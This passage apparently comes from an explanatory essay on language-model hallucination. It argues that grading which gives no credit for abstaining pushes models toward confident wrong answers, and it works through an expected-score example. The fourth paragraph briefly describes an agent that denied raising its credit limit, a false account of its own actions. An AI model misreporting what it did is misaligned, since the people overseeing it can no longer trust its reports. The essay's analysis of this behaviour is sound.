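These results fit the view that hallucination is partly one problem and partly several. Models have distinct weaknesses that lead to different errors, such as missing facts, false beliefs, careless reading and faulty reasoning steps. But grading that gives no credit for admitting a problem encourages models to give a complete answer without disclosing the problem, whichever weakness caused it.

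If this view is right, changing the incentive should turn many kinds of error into abstentions without making the model more capable, while remedying one weakness should produce more right answers of one kind. Song and colleagues' experiment supports the first prediction, since rewarding models for declining unanswerable maths problems also led them to decline unanswerable factual questions. HalluHard supports the second, since search helped far more with research and medical questions than with coding.

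The incentive can't prevent every error, though. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and "I don't know" scores 0, so that a model should answer only if its confidence is above 75%. If it is 95% confident in a popular myth, its expected score for stating the myth is 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 points, but it loses 3 points every time because the myth is false. A heavy enough penalty during training could teach the model to avoid that particular myth, but not to be less confident in others. The model needs better information about the myth, which an option to say "I don't know" doesn't provide.

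An agent's false reports about its own actions fit the view only loosely. The agent that denied raising its credit limit wasn't guessing, although a grader who rewards reassuring reports without checking them could still encourage such denials. Rewarding abstention wouldn't remove that incentive, so the developer would have to check whether the reports are true.

A more direct test would be to reward one model for declining questions about facts it doesn't know, and count all five kinds of error before and after. If its summaries also became more faithful and its reports of its own actions more honest, the case for a single problem would be much stronger. If only its answers about facts improved, developers would have to work on the other kinds of error separately.
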